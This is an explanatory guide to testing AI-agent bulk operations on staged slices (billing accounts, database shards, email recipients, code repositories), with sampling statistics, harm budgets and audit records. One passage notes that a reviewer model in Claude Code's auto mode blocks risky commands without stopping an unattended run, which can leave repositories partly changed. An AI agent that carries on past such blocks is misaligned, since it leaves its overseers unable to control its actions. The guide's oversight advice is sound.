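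Suppose, however, that the copy lacks the linked accounts for contractual reasons, so the agent's run on it passes. The agent then edits up to 20 linked accounts on the live system, and somebody checks each one before the agent continues. The operator has saved the old billing details. On average, the agent corrupts its first account after two or three edits, and the operator restores it.

If all 20 had passed, the operator could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 14% among linked accounts. That would have excluded this fault, but at a 14% failure rate the agent would still corrupt about 67 of the other 480 linked accounts.

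After a failure, the operator revises the instruction and draws 20 new linked accounts. It's best to decide beforehand how much damage these attempts may do in total. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), a paper on automating gradual releases, sets a total budget for harm before the release begins and divides it among the stages. Holding some back may help if the feature is likely to change during the release. In the billing job, a budget of five corrupted linked accounts covers five failed wordings, since the agent stops at the first corrupted account each time. If the fifth wording fails, people can edit the linked accounts by hand.

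Once a wording passes, the agent edits the 200 random accounts in batches of 20, with a check after each batch, so that even a fault affecting every account can damage only 20. If this slice passes, the operator can rule out failure rates above 1.5% for the whole list, with 95% confidence. This limit covers kinds of account that nobody listed, but it is an average, so the failure rate in a small group of accounts could still be higher.

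The table gives the figures for the known fault. Each row assumes that the fault is still present when the step begins.

| Step | Real accounts edited | Chance of revealing the fault | Real accounts corrupted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the list | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Edit a complete production copy | 0 | over 99.9% | 0 |
| Edit a copy with no linked accounts | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Edit linked accounts one at a time | up to 20 | over 99.9% | 1 |
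| Edit random accounts in groups of 20 | up to 200 | 33% | 0.3 |

Even with the incomplete copy, the operator should find the fault after it has damaged about one real account, rather than the 200 a full run would have damaged.

### Releasing only what the slices covered

Suppose the corrected instruction passes every step, and the random slice has the same mix of accounts as the list. The operator now has 220 clean live accounts, spread very unevenly:

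| Accounts | Clean so far | Highest plausible failure rate | Remaining accounts that could be corrupted at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 180 | 1.7% | about 1,480 |
| Paying, not linked | 19 | 14.6% | about 1,380 |
| Linked | 21 | 13.3% | about 64 |

The evidence is weakest for the ordinary paying accounts, which nobody was worried about. At 100 units of harm per paying account and one per free account, the possible harm is about 138,000 units for ordinary paying accounts, 6,400 for linked ones and 1,480 for free ones. The operator can let the agent proceed with the free accounts and hold back the rest. Editing *n* accounts without a failure rules out failure rates above about 3/*n*. If the agent edits another 281 ordinary paying accounts correctly, bringing the total to 300, the upper limit on their failure rate falls to 1%, or about 92 accounts.

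The slices may have missed other accounts entirely. If 12 of the ordinary paying accounts use a currency that no other account uses, a random slice of 200 has about a 2% chance of including any of them. People can edit those 12 by hand.

Mirage, a system by Crameri and colleagues, also releases upgrades by group. It groups users' machines by their software and settings, tries an upgrade on one or a few machines in each group, and then releases it to the rest of that group. One trial machine is enough if the whole group reacts the same way. Otherwise, the upgrade can work on the trial machine and fail on others, and Crameri and colleagues expect a few extra trial machines to help only marginally.

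Extra trials help a lot with the linked accounts because the failures are common and scattered through the group. But if the agent failed only on ten linked accounts that had two parent companies, a slice of 20 would have a 33% chance of including at least one of them. Giving those ten their own stratum would work better than adding trials.

The operator doesn't have to release a whole stratum at once. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a framework that makes each stage as large as the results so far allow within a risk limit. A simple version for the free accounts is to accept at most 15 corrupted accounts in any wave. After 180 clean accounts, the failure rate is probably below 3/180, so the next wave can contain 900 accounts. Each later wave can be five times the total so far, which gives waves of 5,400 and 32,400 and then the last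 51,120. A script has to check every edited account, because unchecked accounts provide no evidence about the failure rate. The waves also have to follow the hashed order.

Each of those limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chances accumulate. *Balancing Risk and Reward* deals with this by requiring that

1 − (1 − *Δ*₁)(1 − *Δ*₂)… ≤ *δ*

where *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding the budget at any point and each *Δ* is the share of it allowed to one stage. With a total of 5% and five waves, each wave gets about 1%. The 3 in the approximation then becomes about 4.6, and each wave can be only about 3.3 times the total so far. The stricter rule adds one wave to the release.

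LinkedIn's settings would be too lenient here. Its algorithm accepts up to a 20% chance of expanding a release that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of stopping a safe one, because LinkedIn can identify bad releases quickly. If the evidence is unclear after seven days, the algorithm recommends expanding. When Xu and colleagues replayed it on 484 past experiments, it cut the time needed to reach half the users by about 50%. These settings are sensible for a feature that engineers can switch off, but unclear evidence is a reason to wait when edits stay in place until somebody reverses them.

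### Leaving out the edge-case step

A shorter design would freeze the list, run the copy, edit 220 random accounts and release everything if they pass. It uses the same number of live accounts but needs no strata.

If the copy again contains no linked accounts, the shorter design has about a 36% chance of catching the fault and corrupts about 129 accounts on average, compared with about one for the longer design. But if a fault affects 1% of accounts of every kind, each design has an 89% chance of catching it. In that case, the operator gains nothing from studying the data, choosing strata and checking linked accounts one by one.

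The shorter design is therefore better when the items are uniform, such as 100,000 image files that one program produced in one format. It can also be better when faults are easy to repair. Suppose the operator thinks there's a one-in-ten chance that a fault like the one in the linked accounts exists and that testing on the copy doesn't reveal it. The edge-case step then saves about 13 accounts on average. Spending a day looking for edge cases isn't worthwhile if each account takes ten minutes to repair, or about two hours in total, but it probably is if a large customer gets the wrong invoice for each corrupted account.

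An operator who knows little about the data may also do better starting with the random slice, because any strata would be guesses. Reading 220 random accounts is a good way to learn what the list contains. If some look odd, the operator can make a stratum of accounts like them and test it before the release.

Urgency is a weaker reason for a shortcut. Crameri and colleagues let a software vendor skip every stage for an urgent upgrade it is confident about, but Cloudflare's 2019 outage began with this kind of shortcut.

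### Shards

If the agent can edit single records, a trial on ten from each of 100 shards will avoid most of the design effect and show whether the command works with every shard's layout. It won't show how long the command takes on a full shard, whether the disk fills up, or whether other programs have to wait for records the agent has locked. After the small trial, the operator still needs to run the command on at least one whole shard, preferably the largest.

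Some commands can't run on only ten records. Changing the type of a date field, for instance, usually applies to a whole table. The slice then has to consist of complete shards, and the operator should choose shards that differ from each other.

Mirage's method of grouping machines could help here. Each machine compares its libraries, settings and other relevant files with those on the vendor's reference machine. Where Mirage can read the files precisely, it groups machines that have exactly the same differences. An operator could compare each shard's software version, table layout, settings and record age with those of a reference shard.

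Suppose this produces three groups of shards: 80 ordinary ones, 15 with an older layout and five from another company's database. The operator takes one shard from each group. If the command breaks all five shards from the other company, this slice is certain to reveal the problem, while three random shards would have only a 14% chance. If it breaks only two of the five, this slice has a 40% chance.

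The order is a separate choice. Crameri and colleagues note that starting with the machines most like the vendor's can get an upgrade to users sooner on average, while starting with the least similar machines moves debugging earlier. For shards, the operator can first run the command on copies of the most unusual ones, then begin the live run with an ordinary shard that has a fresh backup. This gives both advantages, except that a copy may not carry the live shard's load.

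### Email recipients

Companies that send bulk email often start with their most engaged readers. Google's *Email sender guidelines* recommends starting with a low volume to engaged users and increasing it slowly. This protects the sender's reputation with Gmail, because people who want the messages are less likely to report them as spam, and frequent reports make Gmail more likely to treat the sender's later messages as spam. Google tells senders to keep the reported spam rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Bluecore's *Gmail Deliverability Best Practices* advises senders having trouble with Gmail to email only their most engaged subscribers, defined as those who have engaged within the last 15 or 30 days.

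This is good advice about delivery, but engaged readers are a poor test of content. They probably have working addresses and up-to-date records, and they already know the sender. Suppose the agent writes "Dear" followed by a blank whenever a first name is missing. Of 100,000 recipients, 5,000 have no first name on file, but only 50 of those are among the 20,000 engaged readers. A random slice of 200 engaged readers has a 39% chance of including the mistake, compared with over 99.9% for a random slice of 200 from the whole list.

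The problem is worse if the message concerns inactivity. A notice that the company will soon close unused accounts doesn't apply to anyone who opened an email last week.

A small slice is also too small to measure the rate of spam reports well. One report from 200 recipients is already 0.5%, which is above Google's limit, but no reports from 200 recipients rules out only rates above 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 recipients with no reports. Even then, the result would apply only to people like them, so a lack of complaints from engaged readers is weak evidence about people who have forgotten they signed up.

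The operator can avoid the conflict by testing the content before anyone on the mailing list receives a message. The agent writes all the emails and saves them as drafts. People read a random sample, along with drafts for recipients with missing names, lapsed accounts or other unusual details. The operator can also send a few messages to colleagues to test the links and layout. The mail system later sends all the saved drafts unchanged.

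After that, it is sensible to start with engaged readers and mix in a small number of other recipients to see how they react. Google also advises senders who change the format of their bulk email to increase the volume of the new format gradually. Small early batches matter more here than in the billing job because there are no old values to restore, and correcting a mistake means sending a second email to people who may not have wanted the first.

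### Repositories

Since a bad pull request costs little more than reviewers' time, the operator can afford a broad slice.

Suppose 30 teams each have 20 repositories, 600 in total, and use four languages and five build systems (the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run). That makes 600 possible combinations of language, build system and team, although many won't exist. A slice of 30 could take one repository from each team, chosen so that every pair of language and build system in use appears at least once. If the agent fails on everything written by one team, perhaps because of how that team arranges its files, this slice will include one of the failing repositories. A random slice of 30 would include at least one about 64% of the time. Repositories without automated tests need a stratum of their own, because they have no tests to catch the agent's mistakes.

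Published advice for agents is usually less specific about which items to start with. In its documentation for a code-changing agent, AWS recommends trying a transformation on sample codebases, refining it and then running it in bulk, with developers reviewing the results. In a blog post about its own product, AWS says that a software company ran its pilot on "representative repositories" and finished a migration in 2.5 weeks instead of the expected 12, with a 100% success rate.

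The AWS agent also learns from its previous runs. This may improve its work, but by the last repository it may be following different lessons than when it passed the pilot. The operator can freeze the lessons after the pilot, if the tool allows it, or check a few fresh repositories whenever the lessons change.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews commands and blocks risky ones. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks don't stop an unattended run, so a repository where the agent was blocked could be left partly changed. The operator should hold back that repository and any others of the same kind.

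### The record to keep

Anyone who later has to explain why the agent damaged an account will need to know how the operator chose the slices. For the billing job, the record could be short:

| Entry | What the operator saves |
|---|---|
| List | The 100,000 frozen IDs, what each refers to, and the time of the freeze |
| Seed or salt | The value, its source, and the code that used it |
| Strata | The query that defines each one, its size, and the number of accounts drawn |
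| Exclusions | The 12 accounts in the rare currency, any accounts the agent skipped, and the reason for each |
| People | Who defined the strata, approved the exclusions and checked the results, and which choices the agent proposed |

Medicare audits are a demanding model for documenting how a sample was chosen. Contractors for CMS, the US agency that runs this health insurance programme, check a sample of a doctor's or hospital's claims to estimate how much the programme overpaid. Because the result can be a large bill, the agency's 2019 instructions require enough detail for someone else to repeat the draw. The contractor keeps an electronic copy of the list of claims, documents the random number program and any known seed, and records every step of the selection "exactly as done". The worksheets may also include each item's stratum and the reviewer's name and title.

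If a doctor fails to supply the records for a sampled claim, the auditor counts the claim as an overpayment. An operator could likewise count every skipped account as a failure. Twelve skipped accounts would give an otherwise clean slice of 200 a failure rate of 6%, and someone would have to find out why before the release.

When CMS estimates a Medicare overpayment, it usually demands repayment of the lower limit of the estimate, so that it is unlikely to charge a doctor too much. An operator deciding whether to release the remaining items should instead use the upper limit, because customers bear the loss if the estimate is too low.

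Exclusions also have different consequences in the two settings. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) allows auditors to leave out already reviewed claims, claims with no payment, and claims they can't assign to a sampling unit because information is missing. The estimate then covers only the remaining claims, so an excluded claim adds nothing to the bill. In a bulk operation, an account with missing information may be the one the agent is most likely to get wrong. If the operator excludes it from the draw, the record should show that the operator also removed it from the release.
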